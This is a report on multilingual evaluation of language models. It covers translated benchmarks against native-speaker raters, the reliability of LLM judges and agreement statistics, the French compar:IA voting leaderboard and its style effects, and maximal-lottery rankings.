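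A model may lose votes in Arabic because it writes the language clumsily or because voters dislike what its answers say. The reason matters to a developer, because better Arabic training data would fix clumsy writing but would not help if customers disliked the content. A company that needs a chatbot for Arabic-speaking customers this year can ignore the reason, since a model that loses in Arabic is a bad choice either way. The reason also affects how long a result stays useful. Grok 4's successors may write much better Arabic, which would make a 2025 ranking a poor guide to them, whereas a real difference in taste could persist through several generations of models.

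## Native-speaker raters compared with translated benchmarks

Researchers who design their own multilingual test choose both the prompts and the judges, so they can separate some of the causes that Arena's language splits mix together.

Where the prompts come from and who judges the answers are separate choices. The prompts may come from a translated benchmark, which is a test written in one language (usually English) and translated into others, or people in each country may write their own. The judges may be local native speakers, other people who know the language (such as a Spaniard judging answers meant for Mexicans), or a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person (an LLM judge).

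| Who judges | Translated prompts | Locally written prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local native speakers | Show which model local people prefer on shared tasks, but miss questions that only local people would ask | Show which model local people prefer on local questions, but countries are hard to compare because the questions differ |
| Other speakers of the language | Can catch bad grammar and wrong answers, but may not notice what sounds odd or rude locally | Can do the same, but may also miss errors about local facts |
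| LLM judge | Gives a cheap comparison on identical tasks, but does not show whether people agree with it | Covers local questions cheaply, but needs checking against local raters |

Community Alignment's survey put translated prompts to local people, while the French government's comparison site collects prompts from its own visitors.

### How a translated preference test works

Some tests translate the answers as well as the prompts. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is one such test, for reward models and LLM judges. It is based on RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. People had confirmed which answer was better.

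1. Google Translate put the prompts and both answers into 23 languages.
2. People checked the translations. The researchers removed items with several errors and items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".
3. This left 2,869 items in each language, to which the researchers added a separate set on translation for Chinese and German.
4. A reward model or LLM judge gets an item right if it prefers the answer that the English label marks as better.

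The test therefore assumes that people everywhere prefer the same answer as the English-language labelers. To check this, the researchers had native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judge a sample of the translated items. The speakers agreed with the original labels 80% to 87% of the time at first, and 94% to 98% after the researchers refined the data.

Part of that rise may reflect changes to the labels. Gureja and colleagues attributed most disagreements to annotator error, typically choosing a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. They discussed these cases with the annotators and updated the labels to fit what the safety items were meant to test. That is reasonable for a test of safety rules, but someone who prefers the helpful answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The researchers also found cases where a native speaker's preference was the opposite of the English one,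 and they say the benchmark does not explicitly test cultural preferences.

M-RewardBench tests whether an automated judge can still identify the answer with better content after the prompts and answers have been translated. Because the answers are translations, it doesn't measure how well any chatbot writes Hindi.

### What translation errors change

Translation errors seem to affect scores more than rankings. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, estimated that error-free translations would raise models' scores but barely change their order. For one small model, the estimated gain was one to four percentage points, depending on which language model had marked the errors.

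The effect on comparisons between languages can be much larger. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examined a translated maths test on which Google's Gemma 3 27B had scored 98% in English and 45% in Bengali. With corrected questions and a better rule for finding the final answer in the model's text, the scores rose to 100% and 91%. The new rule alone raised the Bengali score to 86%, so most of the apparent weakness in Bengali came from the scoring software.

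Opinions differ on how far to trust machine translation. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a language model rated 99.6% of the translations it assessed as keeping the original meaning, though the paper still calls for checks by bilingual people. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, is more sceptical. It describes a science question that was only half translated and used the wrong Icelandic word for "protist". It also questions the practice of testing a model's Icelandic with material written for American schoolchildren.

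### MENLO: native speakers in 47 language varieties

Even when a question is translated well, a model's answer may sound unnatural. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues at Meta, 2025) examines whether models' answers read as if a native speaker had written them. It covers 47 language varieties, including European and Mexican Spanish, four kinds of English, and Hindi written in Latin letters.

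The prompts began as English templates with gaps for details such as a country, nationality or holiday. One template is about staying with a host family during a holiday, with questions about what preparations a guest might help with and what they symbolise. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled the gaps with local details. The Nepali version can therefore include a Nepali festival, but its questions were still conceived in English. Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how people there express themselves. They used templates to cover the same topics in every language, and put their resources into native-speaker ratings.

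Outside firms recruited the annotators, and Meta selected them by native language and region and screened them with a test. One or two trained experts per language gave them feedback. The paper's total of 1,934 annotators is the sum of those who worked on each quality, so it may include some people more than once. It works out to about ten people per variety for each quality. At least three annotators judged each of the 6,423 pairs of answers, which came from models such as GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 1.5.

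The annotators gave each answer a score from 1 to 5 for one of four qualities:

- **Fluency:** whether the answer is clear, coherent and grammatical.
- **Tone:** whether it is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair.
- **Localised tone:** whether it uses local expressions and suits local manners, for example when explaining how to ask politely for a second helping.
- **Localised factuality:** whether it is correct, complete and relevant to the place. The scoring guide marks down answers that explain basic local knowledge to locals.

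As in PRISM, the answer with the higher score counts as preferred.

Whitehouse and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same chance-adjusted scale as the DICES agreement scores. Averages for individual language varieties ranged from 0.79 (for example, in Czech and Russian) to 0.85 (in Gujarati and Swahili).

The researchers also report that about 80% of pairs of ratings for the same answer were within one point of each other, which is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.84. If a fifth of the pairs were at least two points apart, the common version of alpha, which squares the differences, could not exceed about 0.72, given how widely the scores varied. They may have used a different version of alpha or a cleaner subset of the data.

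Some of the agreement came from the instructions. In a pilot on localised tone, the researchers could not agree reliably even among themselves. After they revised the prompts and guidelines, the share of ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% across five languages, although it fell in Italian. Like those from OpenAI's labelers, these ratings measure whether an answer meets a set standard, which may differ from what people like.

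### Where LLM judges departed from MENLO's raters

Whitehouse and colleagues then tested whether LLM judges could predict which of two answers the native speakers had scored higher, or whether the two had tied. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 42% of the time when it scored answers one at a time and 59% when it was given both together. After training on MENLO's ratings, Llama 4 Scout reached 63%. The researchers describe its agreement with people as comparable to the annotators' agreement with each other. Newer judges may do better than these 2025 models.

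Another trained judge was right 82% of the time in Turkish but 38% in Bengali. However, the test had only about 38 pairs per variety. A judge that was 60% accurate in every variety would typically show a gap of about 35 points between its best and worst results by chance, so most of this 44-point gap could be noise.

The more serious discrepancy is in the win rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers trained using one LLM judge's scores to give more native-like answers. Native speakers and a different LLM judge compared the trained model with the original in the same ten varieties.

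| | New model won | Tied | New model lost | Win rate with ties as half | Elo lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 69.7% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 80% | 241 |
| Native speakers | 55.7% | 9.1% | 35.2% | 60% | 72 |

Native speakers and the LLM judge both preferred the new model overall, but native speakers preferred the old one in more than a third of comparisons, and the LLM judge in fewer than a tenth. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that LLM judges favor a caricature of native style. Another likely reason for the gap is that the new model had learned to score well with a judge trained on the same ratings as the evaluating judge. The evaluating judge was therefore not fully independent, which is much the same problem that developers use held-out raters to avoid.

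LLM judges can also understate a model's advantage. *M-DaQ* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on selected data with one trained on all the data. An LLM judge gave the first model average win rates of 60% to 63% in 18 languages, while native speakers gave it 78% to 85% in six. These figures count ties as full wins, the sets of languages differ, and the study used only seven human experts, or about one per language. Still, evaluators cannot correct LLM judges' scores simply by assuming that they are too high.

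### Why 76% agreement can be no better than 52%

Agreement rates for LLM judges can mislead when one system is much better than the other. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners*, Ogunremi, Jurafsky and colleagues (2026) compared two models that answer spoken questions with a baseline that first turned the speech into text. Three native speakers judged each pair of answers in eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and the researchers compared their consensus with the verdict of an LLM judge, Cohere's Command A.

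The two agreed 75.6% of the time for one system, Qwen2.5-Omni, and 52.4% for the other, OpenAI's GPT-Audio. The first result looks much better until one allows for chance, which is the purpose of a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the native speakers and the LLM judge each prefer the baseline in 82% of pairs, but their choices are otherwise unrelated. They would both pick the baseline in 0.82 × 0.82 = 67% of pairs and both pick the other system in 0.18 × 0.18 = 3%. They would therefore agree on 70% of pairs by chance, even if the judge could not assess individual answers.

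Kappa was almost identical for the two systems, so the formula gives the chance agreement in each case:

| System compared with the baseline | Observed agreement | Implied chance agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 75.6% | 70% | 0.186 |
| GPT-Audio | 52.4% | 42% | 0.185 |

In both cases, the LLM judge's agreement with human raters had a kappa of only about 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ogunremi and colleagues conclude that the judge captures human preferences reasonably well, especially for Qwen2.5-Omni, but the kappa values give no reason to trust it more for that system.

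A low kappa can also be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. In *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), three Danish speakers decided whether each of 100 test questions required local knowledge. They were unanimous on 84 questions, but kappa was only 0.25 because 277 of their 300 answers were "yes". Two people who answered "yes" that often would agree about 86% of the time by chance. Evaluators should therefore publish the agreement rate, kappa and the share of votes for each outcome.

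How well a judge can match human raters also depends on how well the raters agree with each other. GPT-Audio's answers were close in quality to the baseline's, and the three native speakers often disagreed about them, so no judge could have consistently matched all three.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from Microsoft and the Indian data company Karya, made this comparison. It tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Telugu prompt asked why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. Karya recruits its workers mainly from rural and marginalised communities, and they made about 90,000 judgements on their phones.

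When comparing two answers, people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.54, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human votes at 0.49. On the cultural prompts, the figures fell to 0.50 and 0.44. A majority is easier to match than one person's vote, so this comparison slightly favours GPT-4.

The rankings based on GPT-4's choices and on people's choices were fairly similar. Their average Kendall's tau was 0.76, which means that they put 88% of model pairs in the same order. But GPT-4 ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher than people did. When people found that both answers contained invented information, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

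Watts and colleagues had far fewer prompts than votes. In Hindi, their 4,180 comparisons of 20 models used only 20 prompts, so a few unusual prompts could affect the whole ranking, however many people voted.

### The same answer, scored differently by language

An LLM judge can also apply different standards in different languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated evaluators the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, drawn from RewardBench and M-RewardBench. Four were LLM judges that scored from 1 to 5, and four were reward models.

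The LLM judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. The reward models showed a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.81 between a language's average score and the amount of text available in it online. Both types of evaluator therefore gave higher scores in languages that probably made up less of their training data.

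Zhou and colleagues say that professionals produced the translations, whereas M-RewardBench used Google Translate and human checks. Translation errors probably do not explain the pattern, since they would normally lower scores in the languages with less text. The evaluators tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, but this did not explain all the difference between languages.

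The LLM judges also received their instructions in the language they were judging, which may have contributed to the pattern. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, for judging languages other than English, English instructions worked as well as instructions in those languages, or better. But the reward models received no instructions and still showed the pattern.

Comparing two answers in the same language hides this problem. If a judge adds half a point to every answer in Hindi, the same answer still wins. The evaluators often ranked answers correctly more than 90% of the time in every language, even though their scores shifted.

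The shift matters when a developer uses one cut-off for all languages, for example to filter unsafe answers. With one reward model, 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian answers passed the same cut-off. Because of this bias, a judge's average scores cannot show that a model is better in Hindi than in Italian, but the bias alone would not change which of two models has the higher win rate in Hindi.

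### Do translated and local tests rank models the same way?

To see how translation affects a ranking, researchers need to test the same models on translated and locally written questions. Thellmann and colleagues did this with 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages, comparing translations of MMLU, a widely used English multiple-choice exam, with tests written in each country. Here are five of their seven comparisons.

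| Local test | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 95% |
| Norwegian quiz questions | 0.85 | 93% |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 91% |
| Estonian exam questions (a small set of 224) | 0.72 | 86% |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 76% |

The translated exam was a good substitute for local tests that covered similar school subjects, but a poor one for testing knowledge specific to Sweden. The Swedish facts test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, so its format may explain part of the gap.

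High agreement was easy to get in this study because the models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and a very large model will outscore a tiny one on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the translated score helped predict the local score after accounting for a model's size and its reading ability in the language. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons, did so less reliably in two, and added no significant information for the Swedish facts. A company choosing among leading models of similar size can expect less agreement than the table shows.

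*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested knowledge in 91 languages and found that models' rankings in each language were close to the overall ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, came first in 55 languages. In only eight of the other 36 did another model beat it by a statistically significant margin, and a few such results would be expected by chance with 91 languages and many rival models.

These tests have correct answers and do not measure which answers people like. There is some evidence that scores on local tests also match people's preferences more closely than scores on translated ones. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.68 between human judgements and models' scores on a Chinese-language exam, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for translated exams. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025)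 reported correlations of 0.94 for a Korean exam and 0.86 for a translated one. Thellmann and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of this kind did not control for models' general strength.

None of these studies had the same native speakers judge the same models on both translated and locally written prompts. Pariksha had local prompts and local raters but no translated prompts. In a direct test, each rater would judge the models on a random mix of translated and local prompts, matched by subject. If model A won on the translated prompts and model B on the local ones, anyone relying on the translated benchmark would choose the wrong model for that country.

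### One greeting in three languages

The best answer to a request such as "Write the opening line of an email to all the students at our school" can change with the language. In English, "Dear students" works for everyone. Turkish has no grammatical gender, so the writer doesn't have to choose a gendered form there either.

A writer addressing students in German has to choose how to handle gender. "Liebe Schüler" uses the masculine plural, which some readers take to leave out girls. "Liebe Schülerinnen und Schüler" names both girls and boys but is longer. "Liebe Schüler*innen" uses an asterisk to include everyone, but the main regulatory body for German spelling has not accepted it.

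In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) asked ten native speakers of each language about a style guide for inclusive writing. German speakers disagreed sharply over its advice to use the asterisk. The researchers revised the advice so that models use asterisks sparingly and only if the user has already done so. Language authorities for Spanish and Quebec French also discourage some gender-neutral forms.

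Suppose an English test labels the most inclusive greeting as the better answer. After translation into German, that label would favour a greeting with the gender asterisk, even for a school that must follow official spelling. An LLM judge with English instructions might do the same. If a panel of German speakers split 50–50, the evaluator would learn more by comparing age groups and regions, and by adding the school's spelling policy to the prompt.

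### Which native speakers?

Native speakers are not necessarily representative of their country. In Sitaram and colleagues' survey, 76% of respondents had training in linguistics, and the experts in the M-DaQ study had worked in translation or language technology for nearly four years on average. Such people notice grammatical errors that others miss, but may also object to casual language that most users would like. Online recruitment tends to favour educated people in cities. Karya's rural workers are an important exception, but the Pariksha researchers recorded no demographic details except native language, so nobody can compare votes by gender or age.

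Small panels add to the problem, because more votes from the same ten people reduce the noise from individual prompts but cannot show what the rest of the country thinks.

One language label can also cover very different varieties. MENLO separates Mexican from European Spanish, but its only Bengali is the Bangladeshi variety, although tens of millions of people in India also speak the language. Its Arabic varieties are the formal standard language and Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, so a good result is weak evidence of quality in everyday Moroccan Arabic. For some countries, emigrants are easier to recruit online than residents, but their vocabulary and knowledge of local rules may be out of date. Evaluators should therefore ask raters where they live now and how long they have lived there, as well as what language they grew up with.

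An average win rate across MENLO's languages gives Danish as much weight as Hindi, which has many times more speakers, because the dataset has about the same number of items for each variety. Equal weighting is sensible for finding out where models write badly, but a company that wants one figure for all its customers should reweight the languages.

### When each method is enough

Translation gives everyone the same items, which makes countries easier to compare. It is also cheap, since a developer can reuse the items for every new model. Translated items can still reflect what many users want, because many requests are similar across languages. Wu and colleagues found that Arena users writing in six languages wanted much the same kinds of help, most often with writing.

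A translated test with an LLM judge is enough for an early check, such as whether a new model version has become much worse in Korean, or for tasks with answers that software can verify. People should first check a sample of the translations. Before relying on win rates from the LLM judge, the developer should compare the judge's choices with those of native speakers in each language, using outputs from the kind of models it will judge.

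Translated prompts with native-speaker raters work well for a developer who wants to know where a model's writing sounds unnatural. MENLO's method of filling templates with local details is a good compromise for a test that has to cover dozens of languages.

An evaluator choosing a chatbot for the public in a particular country needs local people both to write prompts and to judge the answers. This need not be very expensive. Karya's workers took about five minutes per judgement, so 400 votes in each of five languages would take about 170 hours. The votes should come from many people and cover many prompts. A company that operates in only one country would do better to spend money on more local raters than on identical questions in 20 languages.

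## compar:IA: the French government's model comparison site

compar:IA (IA is French for AI) is a public website where people can write their own prompts in French and judge the answers. France's Ministry of Culture opened it in October 2024 and runs it with DINUM, the government's digital directorate. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that the project began with the question of how to make more French data available for training language models while respecting copyright. French made up only 0.16% of the training text of Meta's Llama 2, and about 1.5% of the conversations in an early public release from Arena. The ministry also wanted to teach the public that chatbots differ from one another and use electricity.

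### How a comparison works

Visitors first agree to the reuse of the data. As on Arena, they then type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and learn the models' names after voting. Before they vote, they can continue the conversation and react to individual messages. Along with the names, the site shows an estimate of the electricity each model used.

In *Which AI is the most expert?*, Erkeletyan describes trying compar:IA with a suggested prompt that asked for arguments for banning AI. The two models turned out to be Google's small Gemma 3 12B and the much larger GLM 4.7 from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Gemma's answer used as much energy as nine minutes of online video, and GLM's used as much as an hour. Suggested prompts account for less than 6% of the total, as most people write their own.

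By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French. The French Ministry of Culture publishes the conversations and votes under an open licence. Before publication, the team uses a language model to check for personal data and drops every conversation found to contain any, about 5% of the total. The ministry now offers a single dataset with more than 675,000 pairs of answers and about 208,000 preferences. Outsiders can use the published data to check the French rankings, which they cannot do with Scale AI's. But developers may not train on answers from proprietary models, which made up 29 of the 104 models available in February, and this limits the data's use for the project's original purpose.

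### Who votes

compar:IA requires no account and does not ask users about their age, education, occupation or location. Termignon and colleagues wanted to protect privacy and make it easy to take part, and they accept the cost, which is that nobody can compare groups of voters or reweight them to match a population.

Voting on compar:IA is unpaid, and the team promotes the site through talks, workshops, schools and universities. Pix, a national platform for teaching and certifying digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it this way in 2026. If each student voted once, their votes would outnumber all those collected by February six to one. This had not happened by late July, when the site's counter stood at about 242,000. Still, one popular course could change the rater pool within a school term.

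The prompts also suggest heavy use in education, as science and education together account for 32% of the topic labels. Professional tasks are probably underrepresented because people know that the ministry may publish whatever they type.

French-speaking voters are not necessarily in France, since votes on French prompts can also come from Brussels, Dakar or Montreal. The registry of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open-source public projects, lists more than 300,000 users in France. That figure comes from compar:IA itself and probably refers to the 300,000 unique visitors that Termignon and colleagues report, many of whom may never have voted.

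For comparison, the research centre Crédoc surveyed a representative sample of 4,145 people aged 12 and over for France's annual digital barometer, according to the telecoms regulator Arcep (2026). It questioned them by phone as well as online, so it could reach people who would never visit a chatbot site. compar:IA has about 60 times as many votes but no record of who cast them. The survey also found that 48% of people had used an AI tool at least once in 2025, according to The Connexion's *AI usage on the rise in France*, so even a perfect sample of French AI users would leave out about half the country.

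### The French leaderboard

compar:IA published its first leaderboard in November 2025. It worked with PEReN, a government centre of expertise on regulating digital platforms, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and the reactions to individual messages. The French model Mistral Medium 3.1 came first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was outside the top ten, according to the French AI school aivancity. The school objected that people can like a model that is not accurate, and that models trained on French text have an advantage. The second point is only a criticism if the ranking is supposed to measure something other than how well models serve people who write in French.

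compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* also warns that the ranking shows users' subjective preferences and not the accuracy of the answers. In the version of 16 June 2026, which covered 112 models, Mistral Medium 3.1 was second with 1146 points, seven behind the leader. If the scores use the usual Elo scale, the leader should win 51% of votes against it and 56% against the tenth model. The order near the top is uncertain. The 95% interval for the first model's rank extended down to eighth place, and the one for the fifth model extended to 23rd.

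### The same models on Arena

*What Wins a Vote?*, an analysis by a member of the compar:IA team and two researchers at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL, compares the French ranking with Arena's from July 2026. Across the 49 models that appear in both, the rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. By a standard approximation, this means about 80% of model pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

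Arena also ranks models using only votes on French prompts. For the 40 models in both that ranking and compar:IA's, the correlation was 0.78, no higher than the correlation between compar:IA's ranking and Arena's overall ranking. If there were distinctive French preferences, compar:IA's ranking should have matched Arena's French ranking more closely. But Arena's French ranking uses fewer votes, and the extra noise lowers the correlation, so such preferences could still exist.

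Disagreements between the sites could have many causes besides nationality. compar:IA's voters ask many school questions, and Termignon and colleagues suspect that the site's publicity encourages questions about French language and culture.

The sites also pair models differently. On compar:IA, 72% of the decisive votes come from random pairs, 19% from pairs that users picked, and most of the rest from pairs that deliberately match a large model with a small one. Arena favours pairs of similar strength. The Bradley–Terry formula does not fully correct for such differences, as Arena's votes between versions of the same model showed. A model's score also depends on its results against opponents that the other site may not offer, and comparing the scores of only the shared models does not remove that influence.

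Models with the same name may still behave differently. compar:IA at first ran open models without a system prompt (standing instructions for how a model should behave), while proprietary models usually came with one. Some of its suppliers may also run compressed versions of the open models.

Testing national taste directly would require showing the same pairs of stored French-language answers to comparable samples of people in France, Belgium and Quebec.

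### Formatting, length and vocabulary

*What Wins a Vote?*, dated 30 September 2026, mainly examines how the presentation of answers relates to voters' choices in 137,293 French votes that named a winner. For each vote, the researchers reconstructed the text on screen when it was cast. They counted bold passages, headings, list items, code blocks and emoji, and measured length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

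They then added these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …))

Each d is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as how much more bold text A's answer has, and each γ is the estimated weight of that feature. The strengths, ξ, account for some models being better liked overall, which is needed because popular models also tend to use more formatting. A typical difference in bold text (one standard deviation) goes with 29% higher odds of winning if the strengths are left out, and 11% higher odds if they are included.

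The table gives the main results from the fit with all the features, for 127,092 votes on 116 models. The last column converts the odds into a win rate for an answer that would otherwise have an even chance.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in odds of winning | Win rate in an even match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
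| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| List items | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Vocabulary variety is the average share of different words in a moving 50-word window, which makes it almost independent of an answer's length. Long answers also tend to have more headings and lists, so the separate figures for those features are less reliable. The results for bold text and vocabulary changed little when the researchers used only random pairs. The dataset does not link votes by the same person, so the true margins of error may be wider than the published ones.

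Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single prompt, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. The figure for vocabulary fell less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. People may rely less on formatting once they have seen more of each model's answers. But users choose whether to continue, so the two kinds of conversation may differ in other ways.

### How the ranking changes without style

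Because the models' scores are so close, the adjustment for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

By late July 2026, the public leaderboard adjusted for length and formatting by default, and users could switch this off. The researchers recorded both versions on 27 July:

| Model | Rank without adjustment | Rank with adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2 | 28 |
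| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |

The result also depends on what counts as style. In the research data, adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well raised it by 43 places in total.

The French government has an interest in French AI companies succeeding, so a public ranking with Mistral near the top might look like favouritism. Blind voting and open data are good safeguards against that, and compar:IA's default setting lowers Mistral's best-placed model by 26 places.

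### Is style a bias or a preference?

The effect of style on votes is a bias if the ranking is meant to show which model answers most accurately. But *What Wins a Vote?* provides no evidence that adjusting for style brings the ranking closer to ability. The paper compared the ranking with seven capability tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

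If the ranking is meant to show which answers these voters like, adjusting it for style removes part of what they like. Headings and bold text can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete. Among shorter answers, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer answers. One would expect this pattern if voters wanted a complete answer but had little use for more text after that.

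In June, the model in 47th place was 113 points behind the leader, so it would have won about 34% of votes against the leader. If a French town hall picked GPT-5.3 because it leads the adjusted ranking, without changing its style, residents might be less happy with it than with a model much lower on that list. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a buyer who plans to set the format and length of the answers. That buyer should still test the model with those instructions, because the adjustment predicts votes from existing answers and does not show how people would react to rewritten ones.

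The researchers recommend publishing both rankings and running an experiment that varies only the formatting of the same content. About 2,900 votes, little more than 1% of the total on the site's counter in July, would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one estimated for bold text. The experiment would show whether formatting itself changes votes, but the site would still have to decide whether its ranking should reflect that.

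Both rankings also assume that every voter reacts to style the same way. Students who skim answers on a phone may like bold text while older readers find it distracting, and the formula would average their reactions. compar:IA would need data on its voters' ages to test for such a difference.

### Extending the service to other countries

compar:IA names Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark as its first pilot countries, and hopes to build a shared European service whose governance the participating countries have yet to agree. The team is aiming for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. By February 2026 it had 1,240 prompts in Danish.

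Termignon and colleagues hope to use the same procedure in every country to study how preferences vary with language and culture. But if voters come through schools in Denmark and through news coverage in Lithuania, the two pools will differ in age as well as nationality. The team is considering optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI, which would help researchers check for such differences. People who choose to answer may differ from those who don't, so each country could also pay a small representative sample to vote on the same site. If the sample and the volunteers ranked the models similarly, the much larger set of volunteer votes would be easier to trust.

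## Robust lotteries: choosing models by their worst group

A representative sample of voters would show which groups disagree, but compar:IA would still publish one ranking for all of them. Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, propose replacing the single ranking with a mix of models that does as well as possible for the group it serves worst. They tested the idea on votes from Arena and HUMAINE.

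### Margins and lotteries

The method starts with the majority margin between two models:

margin of A over B = (votes for A − votes for B) / (votes for A + votes for B)

A 60–40 split gives a margin of 0.2. Half the margin plus ½ gives back the win rate, 60%.

A lottery picks a model at random for each question, with set probabilities such as 70% for model A and 30% for model B. The lottery's win rate against a rival is the average of A's and B's win rates against that rival, weighted 70–30.

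A maximal lottery is a mix of models that wins at least 50% on average against every model. At least one always exists. If one model beats every other head to head, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%. The lottery mixes several models when majority preferences form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this can happen even if every voter has a consistent order of preference. Three of them also worked on the robust lottery paper. A Bradley–Terry ranking cannot show a circle, because its scores rank the models in a single order.

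*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces maximal lotteries to Kreweras in 1965 and, independently, Fishburn in 1984. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), two consistency conditions single out maximal lotteries from all other rules of this kind. One condition requires that if two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. But when the electorates disagree, the result depends on how large each one is.

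The robust lottery removes that dependence by counting each group's votes separately. A mix's worst-group guarantee is its lowest win rate against any rival in any group, and the robust lottery picks the mix with the highest guarantee.

### Three models and two languages

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with three models and two groups of users. Their margins convert to these win rates:

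| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Pool that is 60% English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% | 56% |

The 56% is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20. Model 1 beats both rivals in the pool, so the maximal lottery gives it to everyone. But it wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers, so its worst-group guarantee is 20%.

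The robust lottery is two-thirds model 1 and one-third model 2. A model wins 50% against itself, so the mix does as follows:

| Rival | Among English speakers | Among Spanish speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | ⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 20 = 40% | ⅔ × 50 + ⅓ × 20 = 40% |
| Model 2 | ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 50 = 70% | ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 50 = 70% |
| Model 3 | ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 80 = 80% | ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 80 = 40% |

The guarantee rises from 20% to 40%, and no other mix reaches 40%. A mix with less than two-thirds of model 1 would win less than 40% against model 1 among English speakers. Model 2 is the best choice for the remaining third, because it wins 80% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

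No mix can guarantee a win rate above 50%. Against a copy of itself, a mix wins half the time. That 50% is a weighted average of its win rates against the single models in the copy, so its win rate against at least one of them must be 50% or less.

The robust mix is supposed to help Spanish speakers by protecting them from getting a model that loses badly to some alternative, but it does not necessarily give them answers they like better. Both groups prefer model 1 to the mix by 60–40. Spanish speakers also prefer model 1 to model 2, which is in the mix only because it beats model 3.

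The example also shows that a small change in who is recruited could abruptly change a maximal lottery, and with it the model that half the users get. In a pool that is 51% English, model 1 wins 50.6% against model 3 and gets all the probability. In a pool that is 49% English, model 3 beats model 1 by the same margin, which creates a cycle where each model loses to one of the others. The lottery then gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 49.5% each and model 2 the remaining 1%.

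### The test on Arena votes

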